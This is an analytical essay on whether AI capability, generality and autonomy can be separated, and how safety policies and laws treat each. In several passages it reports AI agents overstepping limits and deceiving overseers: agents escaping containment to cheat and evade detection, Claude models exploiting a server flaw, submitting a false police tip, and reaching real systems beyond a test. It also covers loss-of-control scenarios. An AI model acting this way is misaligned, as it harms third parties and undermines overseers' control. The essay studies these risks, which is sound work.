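If capability, generality and autonomy can be separated, people could try to ban only systems that combine all three. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He says the letters of AGI can stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. By "intelligence" he means competence at cognitive tasks, or capability. He defines full AGI as a system that matches or exceeds top human ability on all three.

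The chapter *Engineering the future* sets out which combinations he would accept. The table includes his examples and adds the self-driving car and the office agent.

| High on | Example | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Auction-bidding bot | Least problematic |
| Generality | Small language model | Least problematic |
| Capability | AlphaGo | Least problematic |
| Capability and generality | "Oracle" that only answers questions | Acceptable with major effort to manage it |
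| Capability and autonomy | Self-driving car | Acceptable with major effort to manage it |
| Generality and autonomy | Office agent of modest skill | Acceptable with major effort to manage it |
| All three | AGI or superintelligence | Forbidden for now |

Aguirre doesn't claim that the permitted systems are safe. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can do terrible damage but isn't dangerous by nature in the way a pet tiger is.

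Aguirre would forbid the triple overlap of capability, generality and autonomy because he thinks this combination makes people so effective and would allow machines to replace them wholesale. A system that lacks one of the three still needs people to direct it, to cover the tasks it can't do or to supply the skill it lacks. A superhuman system with all three would have goals and powers beyond those of its owners, who could not understand or predict it. Aguirre expects such a system to absorb power from whoever built it. He thinks many of the dangers, including mass unemployment and conflict between states, would remain even if it reliably did what people wanted.

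He would also allow several limited components to be combined into a system that is both general and highly capable, provided it stays under strict human control. For autonomous parts, he wants guaranteed limits on what they can do, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a leading AI model, though he hopes mathematical proofs about programs will eventually make it possible.

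Aguirre defines AGI as autonomous, but that doesn't show that other capable systems must be autonomous. His proposal depends on capability being separable from autonomy, because otherwise the highly capable oracle he permits couldn't exist.

The loop is a more serious problem for him. A general oracle that outdoes the best experts already has two of the three properties, and its owner could add autonomy in an afternoon. His line is clearly defined but easy to cross, which may be why he also wants hard limits on the computing power companies use to train and run AI.

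### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 show

The market has mostly developed as Branwen predicted. The leading companies now sell their best models as agents and use them heavily themselves, whereas Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

Drexler was partly right too. He predicted that people would keep making the strategic decisions, and OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, while agents do little of the high-level planning. But this may be because current agents are poor at choosing problems, in which case the companies might hand over more of these decisions once the agents improve.

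The agents also partly support the view that a small change can make a capable system autonomous. Companies turned models that began as text predictors into agents by adding tools and a loop, but they also trained the models to finish long tasks, which was a substantial further change.

Agents' behaviour gives some support to the training reading. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These agents exercised far more autonomy than anyone had permitted. But they were already working as agents, with tools and a task to finish. Their behaviour is a warning about current training methods, and it doesn't show what a general model would do if its developers had trained it only to predict.

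The spread of agents doesn't affect whether a highly capable system must be autonomous by definition. AlphaFold still runs only when a scientist starts it, and Anthropic's models lost none of their skill when the company cut their access to live websites during tests.

The training reading is the one that new evidence could settle. If LawZero or anyone else built a Scientist AI that matched the leading agents across many subjects and showed no sign of goals, that would refute the reading for general systems as well as narrow ones. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because the method might just need too much computing power to work at that scale.

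## Which mistakes about risk come from treating the three as one?

A system can be highly capable without being autonomous, and the reverse is also true. Someone who infers a system's capability, generality or autonomy from one of the others may prepare for the wrong danger. Four inferences of this kind are common enough to examine here.

### "It's very capable, so it will act on its own"

This inference goes from what a system can do to what it will do unasked. It leaves out whether anyone has given the system tools and permission, and whether it would use them unprompted.

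The worst effect of treating the three as one is that people who expect the danger to come from a runaway machine pay less attention to the person using it. A system that only answers questions can still help that person do a lot of harm, for example by giving a poisoner a recipe. Anthropic released one Claude model with safeguards to limit its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, mentions underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI tools to people who lack the skill to mount an attack without them.

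Suppose ten million people use a chatbot and ten of them want to make a poison. Refusing to answer might stop some of them, but restricting the chatbot's autonomy won't stop any, because it already does nothing until they ask.

Evidence supports the worry about capable systems acting alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

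But AISI had given Mythos 5 a hacking task, deliberately connected it to the internet and run it without its usual cyber safeguards. The model was also just as capable in the 34 runs where it stayed within bounds, so capability alone can't explain the other nine.

### "It isn't autonomous, so it's safe"

When a system responds only to requests and a person decides what to do with its answers, that person can prevent harm from its mistakes, as long as they can recognise them. This safeguard fails when the person wants to cause harm, or when the answer is dangerous no matter who has it.

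The clearest recent case concerns cryptography, which protects payments, passwords and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that take too long to solve. On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that both companies' researchers had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. They made the discoveries separately, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical, so they have been there since the methods were designed.

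The companies haven't disclosed how much of the work the models did unaided, but this makes little difference to the danger. A method for breaking a code works equally well whether a machine found it alone or helped a mathematician find it, and anyone who obtains the method may not need AI to use it.

The companies' precautions are consistent with this, because they mostly control who can learn what. The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and kept their methods and exact timelines secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Switching off every AI agent in both companies would not remove the weaknesses or people's knowledge of them.

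The lasting remedy is to replace the affected cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency, already has standards based on different mathematics, and both companies now plan to finish moving to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

It is unclear how serious the danger is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US government notices from December 2. In one, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if few people know the methods now and more will work them out later. A spy could also record encrypted messages today and read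 them once a method is available.

An AI system with a low autonomy rating can still give people dangerous knowledge. That knowledge hurts nobody until someone acts on it, so safety depends on everyone who has it, and the rating doesn't cover them. Proposals for tool AI, which would stop a capable system from acting, have to deal with this hazard separately.

A system that is neither autonomous nor especially capable can still hurt a patient who trusts its wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, cites a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions, though newer models probably do better.

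### "It isn't very capable, so it's safe"

A weak system can't design a weapon or break a code. But many harmful acts are easy, and the risk of those depends mainly on whether the system has the opportunity. The land mine that Scharre and Horowitz compared with a toaster is an extreme example of a weak system that can still do harm.

A milder one happened in Philadelphia on July 18, 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website with a form for tips from the public.

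The model wrote in the form, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall someone in the area who matched the description. The website contained no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

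Filling in a web form takes very little skill. What the model needed was an opportunity, and it had one for three reasons:

- **Access.** The test ran on the live internet, with real websites.
- **Permission.** Anthropic had banned the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive. It hadn't banned submitting forms.
- **No supervision.** Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it.

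The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached the police. A more convincing one might have wasted several days of detectives' time or led them to an innocent person. The police department still called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Low capability may even have contributed. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A model with better judgment might have recognised that it shouldn't produce example content for a real murder inquiry. Small models are also cheap to run, so companies have a reason to use them for large batches of routine work that nobody reads closely.

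Other cases in Anthropic's report did take skill. Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, couldn't reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, then found a flaw in that code and used it to run commands on the server. Haiku might well have been unable to do this. More capability therefore makes more kinds of harm possible, but almost any system with access can still do the simple kinds.

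We can't tell from the report whether strong models take unintended actions more often than weak ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed or the share of runs in which these actions occurred.

### "AGI has arrived, so people will lose their jobs, or lose control"

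In the older sense of AGI, the premise is only about capability and generality. Both conclusions are about what happens once people put the AI to work, which also depends on where they decide to deploy it and how much they delegate to it.

AI reduces the number of jobs only if employers adopt it, hand tasks over to it, and use the time saved to produce the same amount with fewer people rather than more with the same number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies. But actual use in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

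Studies of Denmark and the United States found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies found that in the most affected occupations, employment fell for early-career workers while it held steady or rose for their older colleagues. All of these studies predate the latest models and can't show what AGI would do, but they do show that employment depends on more than what AI can do.

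The effect on wages and jobs also depends on which tasks employers delegate. The Safety Report describes research which found that automating the expert parts of a job tends to open it to more people at lower wages, while automating the parts a novice could do tends to raise wages and reduce the number of jobs.

The opposite mistake is to expect no job losses until AI is autonomous. Four months after ChatGPT came out, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. ChatGPT was a long way from AGI and did nothing until someone typed a request. It had this effect because clients could ask it for a paragraph instead of hiring somebody.

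Loss of control requires more steps. The Safety Report uses the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Three things would have to be in place:

1. **Sufficient capabilities.** The system can undermine human control, for instance by hiding what it does, carrying out long plans and evading attempts to stop it.
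2. **A harmful propensity.** It tends to use those abilities against people's intentions, because someone directed it to or because its training gave it the wrong goals.
3. **An enabling environment.** People deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do harm.

The report further divides the environment into how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it is authorised to do. For example, an AI that can reach cloud computing services could try to copy itself there, while a customer-service chatbot has no such opportunity.

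AGI would probably meet much of the first condition, since a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks should be able to plan, persuade and deceive. AGI alone wouldn't meet the second or third.

Some of the Safety Report's judgments about the first condition quickly became outdated. In February it said that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that agents could not plan and book travel. By November, METR was measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours on its harder software tasks. The first condition is therefore easier to meet, but the other two are still necessary.

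A stronger objection is that the conditions aren't independent. A system that can break into computers can obtain access nobody gave it, which is why the report's wording is "have or can gain". Competition also pushes companies to spend less on safeguards and to grant wider permissions as models improve. Given these pressures, it may be reasonable to expect AGI to lead to loss of control. But that forecast is partly about companies and governments, which could act differently.

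People might lose control of AI even if no system rebels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that people could deliberately release highly agentic systems, or that AI could gradually accumulate economic, cultural and governmental influence. The gradual route consists almost entirely of decisions to delegate, each of which might look sensible at the time. It could begin well before people agree that AGI has arrived.

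### Does risk grow with the control people give up?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people increase as AI agents become more autonomous. They collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents could help or harm, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. They then considered how each value would be affected as people gave agents more control.

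They conclude that more autonomy amplifies the risk for nine of the 14, including privacy, safety and security, and brings both risks and benefits for the other five, such as efficiency. For example, an agent with more tools can save its owner more time, but one connected to a bank account to shop could also empty the account.

In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning with other systems and found the error. A fully automatic response could have started a nuclear war, even if the computers had no intelligence.

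The argument is persuasive when everything else stays the same. If a model can make mistakes, removing the person who might catch them usually adds risk. Exceptions include a robot that defuses a bomb so that no human has to stand next to it, and a job in which human intervention makes the result worse. Mitchell and colleagues also analyze plausible harms rather than count accidents, so they can't show how fast risk grows.

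Even if supervision makes a particular agent safer, a supervised system isn't necessarily safer than a different, unsupervised one. A supervised code-breaking model can be far more dangerous than an unsupervised thermostat. Mitchell and colleagues warn against treating low autonomy as safe. In their analysis, some of the risk for seven of the 14 values comes from the underlying model and is present at every level of autonomy.

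Their five-level scale also mixes capability with autonomy. At the lowest level, a program displays the model's output. At higher levels, the model chooses between steps, picks tools and decides when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code. That wording would put a coding agent at the top even if a person had to approve its every action. The paper's text defines a fully autonomous agent more narrowly, as one that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance, which excludes the supervised agent.

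Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of full autonomy and keep some human control. They apply this to AGI as well, disagreeing with those who think any AGI would be fully autonomous. Like Aguirre's proposal, their position makes sense only if people can limit autonomy as capability increases.

### Which harms go with which combination?

The table pairs some common combinations with the harm most typical of each. "Autonomy" here means how much the system does without human involvement, whether or not anyone permitted it.

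| Capability | Generality | Autonomy | Typical harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | People trust wrong answers | Harmful medical advice from a chatbot |
| High | Low or high | Low | People misuse correct answers | A method for breaking encryption |
| Low | High | High | Simple mistakes that nobody catches in time | The false police tip |
| High | Low | High | A failure in one field, too fast for people to stop | A trading program that sells in error |
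| High | High | High | Skilled actions that nobody authorised | Mythos 5 in AISI's test |

Each harm needs a different precaution. Better accuracy reduces wrong answers but makes the answers more useful to a criminal. An approval step might have stopped the false tip, but it would not stop an attacker who is also the approver.

The rows aren't in order of severity, because severity depends heavily on what the system can access and what it is doing. The false tip could have been much worse if the model had been able to send it directly to armed officers. The rows can also overlap, as when a criminal gives an autonomous agent its target and lets it run.

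Generality mostly affects how far a harm spreads. The harm from a faulty trading program stays in the markets, but a flaw in a general model can appear in a hospital, a bank and a school on the same day, because all three may be using that model.

### The case for assuming the worst

The best argument for treating capability, generality and autonomy as one is that a system's mix of them can change faster than its safeguards. Someone can turn a capable tool into an agent in a day. A developer can't recall published weights, the numbers a model learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. A planner who approves a model because it only answers questions is relying on every future user not to turn it into an agent.

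It is risky to rely on every group that downloads a model to limit its autonomy. Suppose 1,000 groups download a model and each has a 1% chance of letting it run unsupervised with wide access. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

A system can also gain access by accident. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and found three. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only after discovering in August that the search had missed some transcripts. For months, the model had wider access than its developer knew. A planner who trusts the documented profile of such a system will underestimate the risk.

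Before releasing a model, and especially before publishing its weights, planners should assess the most harmful use they can realistically foresee, whether the model or a person would carry it out. They should consider what the model could do at the highest autonomy anyone might give it, but that isn't always the most harmful use. If a model can break codes, the worst case may be a person who asks it one question and keeps the answer.

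The other adjustment applies to models that stay on the developer's computers. The developer can restrict these models later, as Anthropic did when it cut web access during its evaluations, so a mistaken decision about autonomy is easier to reverse. But dangerous knowledge that users have already obtained is as hard to take back as published weights.

### Judging what is actually there

The same assumption misleads an inspector judging a single deployment. A hospital might use a leading model only to draft appointment letters, which a receptionist reads before sending. If the inspector assumes the most autonomous use, the hospital has to meet safety standards suited to an unsupervised surgeon. It also gets no credit for the receptionist's check, so it has one less reason to pay for it.

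The inspector should still find out how easily the setup could change. If any employee can turn off the review step, that is a fact about this deployment and belongs in the assessment, but the inspector shouldn't assume that someone has already turned it off.

Worst-case assumptions are least useful after something has gone wrong, because investigators need to know what happened. "A powerful autonomous AI broke into real systems" would describe both AISI's test and the incidents in which Claude reached the internet through a misconfiguration. In both, Claude ran without its usual cyber safeguards. But AISI intended its model to have internet access, while the access in the other incidents was accidental. A better check of the connection might have prevented the accidental cases, whereas AISI had to change its policy and no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

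Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Containment and monitoring address the security failure. Better containment wouldn't fix the other two, which need changes in how the models reason and behave.

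The same analysis applies to the false police tip. Anthropic could have kept the model off live websites, told it not to submit forms, reviewed its actions within a day, or used a model with better judgment. Only the last option concerns capability, and it is the least certain to have worked, since stronger Claude models also took unintended actions on real websites.

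## Do company safety rules and laws keep the three apart?

Company safety policies and laws impose duties when an AI system meets some condition. The condition might be that the system can help someone make a weapon, handles many kinds of task, works unattended, or can open sensitive files. Policies and laws use all four conditions, and some combine several in one definition.

### Anthropic's safety levels

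Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. The first version, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it showed "low-level autonomous capabilities".

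The "or" in the definition of ASL-3 put two different dangers on one level. A model that could teach a novice to make nerve gas would be at ASL-3 even if it never acted without being asked. A model that could copy itself onto rented computers would also be at ASL-3, even if it couldn't answer questions about chemistry. The level alone didn't show whether the danger was people misusing the model or the model acting on its own.

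Anthropic has since split this level up, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, it changed "ASL" from a label for models to a label for sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds now determined which safeguards a model needed. The autonomy threshold, which concerned a model's ability to replicate and adapt by itself, became a checkpoint that led to more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but had since decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards.

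The same revision added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two thresholds, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. After using a ladder of safety levels for 18 months, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level before it was needed, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This reason is close to the general argument against ladders.

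A May 2025 change at Anthropic shows why the dangers need separate safeguards. The company reasoned that the weapons threat came from many users reaching an unguarded model, while the threat from automated research came mostly from a model sabotaging the company from inside. A filter that blocks dangerous answers helps against the weapons threat but does little about sabotage.

The current version took effect in July 2026 and has four thresholds. The last column is an analysis and isn't part of the policy.

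| Threshold | When a model or its use reaches it | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | It significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Capability |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | It can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise need | Capability |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, it has extensive access, and it has some ability to act alone and conceal what it does | Reliance, access and autonomous capability |
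| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed because of it | Autonomous capability, or its effects |

Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", acknowledging that some of the conditions concern deployment. The misalignment threshold also combines several properties but, unlike ASL-3, joins them with "and", so a system that reaches it has all of them. A single ladder can't express this kind of rule for combinations.

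The policy also imposes a duty that depends on how autonomously a model is actually used. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If a person directed each experiment instead, the reports would have to cover the same model only if it met another criterion.

The policy's term "highly capable" still mixes capability with autonomy, because it applies only to models that reach the automated research threshold. A model that could solve any physics problem but couldn't run a research programme would not qualify. Some of the strictest commitments, such as outside review of heavily redacted reports, depend on this label.

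That threshold is also hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level research, but said ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Under the current policy, doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, double speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

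### OpenAI's disappearing autonomy category

The beta version of the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), released in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or below in all four after safeguards were applied. A high rating for autonomy could therefore block a model that rated low in every other category.

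This was a profile, but "model autonomy" itself covered several properties. A model could rate high by legally turning a small sum of money into a much larger one with minimal human direction, which requires the ability to work alone. It could also rate high by doing open-ended machine-learning tasks in a company's production code, which is a research skill that a model has whether or not somebody checks each change.

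OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of risk, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but which don't trigger safeguards in the same way. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that the aim was to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought long-range autonomy could lead to severe harm but didn't yet meet these criteria.

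I think the change was an improvement, because the ability to work alone for a week is dangerous only if the model can do something harmful in that time. Autonomy is still part of more specific thresholds in the framework. A model reaches the high level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and the critical level if it can fully automate AI research. So the step from high to critical is partly a step from assisting researchers to working independently, much like OpenAI's own step from intern to researcher.

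The critical level for cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting serious flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". A model that needed an expert's help at every step wouldn't fit that part of the definition, however dangerous it was in the expert's hands. OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra in August, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

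OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, on the grounds that its risks didn't fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by this reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation but added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet requirements in California and the EU. The new document has separate risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is related to the dropped persuasion category, and for loss of control, cyber attacks and weapons.

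*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. Thresholds also need people to apply them, and Bilge (2026), who writes for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether models reached them.

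### Three definitions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses autonomy, generality and capability in separate definitions.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes autonomy: the system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Both a chatbot and an unattended agent easily meet this condition. The definition also requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, which excludes a thermostat because it only follows a rule that a person gave it.

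A general-purpose AI model is defined as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. AlphaFold isn't one, however well it predicts protein structures. Companies that put general-purpose models on the market have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. These duties apply whether customers use the model as a chatbot or an agent.

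Capability is the main test for "systemic risk", which brings further duties, such as testing for serious dangers and reporting incidents. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Operations are easy to count but are only a rough measure of capability. A developer with a more efficient training method could build a more capable model and stay below the threshold.

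Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, and one criterion combines capability, generality and autonomy. That criterion covers benchmark results, the number of tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its "level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it has access to. Other criteria include the size of the model and its training data, and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

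The annex doesn't assign weights to its criteria. One model might qualify mainly for its breadth and another for its many users, and both would have the same duties. Mixing criteria is less harmful here than in a level scheme, because the criteria are evidence for a decision about a particular model, and officials can explain which ones mattered.

"Autonomy" also changes meaning between the definition and the annex. The definition describes how much independence designers gave a system. In the annex, the word makes most sense as the ability to work alone, because the annex is about a model before anyone has built it into a particular product, when there are no users to decide how closely to supervise it.

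The Act also sets duties for high-risk uses, which it lists by purpose, such as deciding whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. For these uses, human oversight must fit "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This rule about permitted autonomy applies only after a system's purpose has made it high-risk.

### A ban on superintelligence and its warning signs

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. One covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the other covers any system that could work out how to destroy humanity, or strip it of power, and then do so.

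The first definition requires capability and generality but not autonomy, so a machine that outthought everyone but only answered questions would be illegal. Sanders's own description does include autonomy. He asked whether people really want a superintelligence that, once smarter than humans, "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defined superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and might modify itself to escape control.

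The sponsors' wording has also changed. In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar proposed banning systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a lower standard than beating them, and current models already match people on many tasks. Marcus (2026) responded to this earlier proposal in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Marcus wanted an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

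The bill would also ban any system with even one of the six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" it lists, which are traits that could lead to superintelligence. The table sorts the five described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

| Trait | Property | Could a system that only answers questions have it? |
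|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Autonomous capability for "automating", capability for "accelerating" | Yes, by speeding up people's research |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | Capability, and access to carry out the attack | Perhaps, if writing the attack is enough |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Capability | Yes |
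| Deceiving people | Capability | Yes |
| Modifying its own functions | Capability and access | Probably not |

None of these traits requires generality, so a narrow program that designs nerve agents could be illegal. The traits also don't depend on what the system is permitted to do on its own, so a developer who required human approval for everything it did would still be breaking the law if it had one of them.

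Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw systems in use today because of what future ones might do. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors claimed that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits listed in the bill. The magazine also objects that the criminal penalties, which go up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. With penalties that severe, companies need to know exactly what each trait means.

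It is unclear when an AI has the research trait. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* says Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That counts as "the capacity to automate" research only if a quarter of the work is enough. The bill adds "or greatly accelerate", which is easier to satisfy. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic's own threshold is stricter because it covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

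The sponsors could reply that the law is meant to catch today's systems. A ban that began only at superintelligence would come too late if the system could already resist it, so the law has to stop development at an earlier sign. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement cited a recent attack on the company Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had broken out of a safety test. Sanders argued that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, letting them build more advanced products is irresponsible. Casar added that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

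This is a good reason to set the line early, but it doesn't justify including every trait on the list. Deceiving people is a particularly poor warning sign, because almost any fluent chatbot can tell a convincing lie on request. Dangerous systems differ from others in their tendency to deceive the people in charge of them without being asked, not in their ability to deceive.

The ban on these traits also fits awkwardly with the rest of the bill. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which companies with a charter could resume. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI and hoped for medical breakthroughs. But if leading models already have one of the traits, the ban would keep them off the market after the pause ended, unless developers could remove the trait. According to the sponsors'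 summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but removing an ability from a model is much harder than withdrawing permission to use it.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. This would narrow the law to one kind of autonomous capability. The new bill would still need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without explanation, according to Reason.

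### Microsoft's order of priorities

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets out how the company's own models should behave. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, but has no thresholds. According to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

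This rule keeps capability and autonomy apart by naming each as something a model should give up when it conflicts with control. It applies equally to weak and strong models, and it targets models that act with more autonomy than people permit. A model that followed the code would have stopped at the restrictions that Claude worked around. But a written rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it, and Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft code in training.

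### One model, sold twice

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In January it sells the model as a question-answering service. A city welfare office uses the service to translate applicants' documents, and an official reads each file and decides the claim. In June the company adds tools and sells the same model as an agent. The office gives the agent access to the case files and lets it decide claims on its own.

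The table shows whether the duties change between January and June, assuming the company follows both voluntary policies and Microsoft's draft, and the EU Act's high-risk duties and the US bill are in force.

| Rule | Do the duties change? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Probably not | The weapons and research thresholds depend on the model, and sabotage at a welfare office is unlikely to lead to a global catastrophe |
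| OpenAI's framework | Perhaps | The capability levels stay the same, but a major change in deployment can require a new assessment |
| EU AI Act, for the model | No | Its generality and training are the same |
| EU AI Act, for its use | Yes | Deciding benefit claims is high-risk, while translating documents for an official generally isn't |
| US superintelligence bill | Probably not | The ban and the pause apply to the model in either form, though new tools might let it modify itself |
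| Microsoft's draft code | No | The same priorities apply, though an agent has more opportunities to break them |

An advantage of rules that depend on the model is that they apply in January, before anyone has built the agent, so the company can't avoid a weapons test by promising to offer the model only for answering questions. They also still apply if a customer turns the service into an agent without telling the company.

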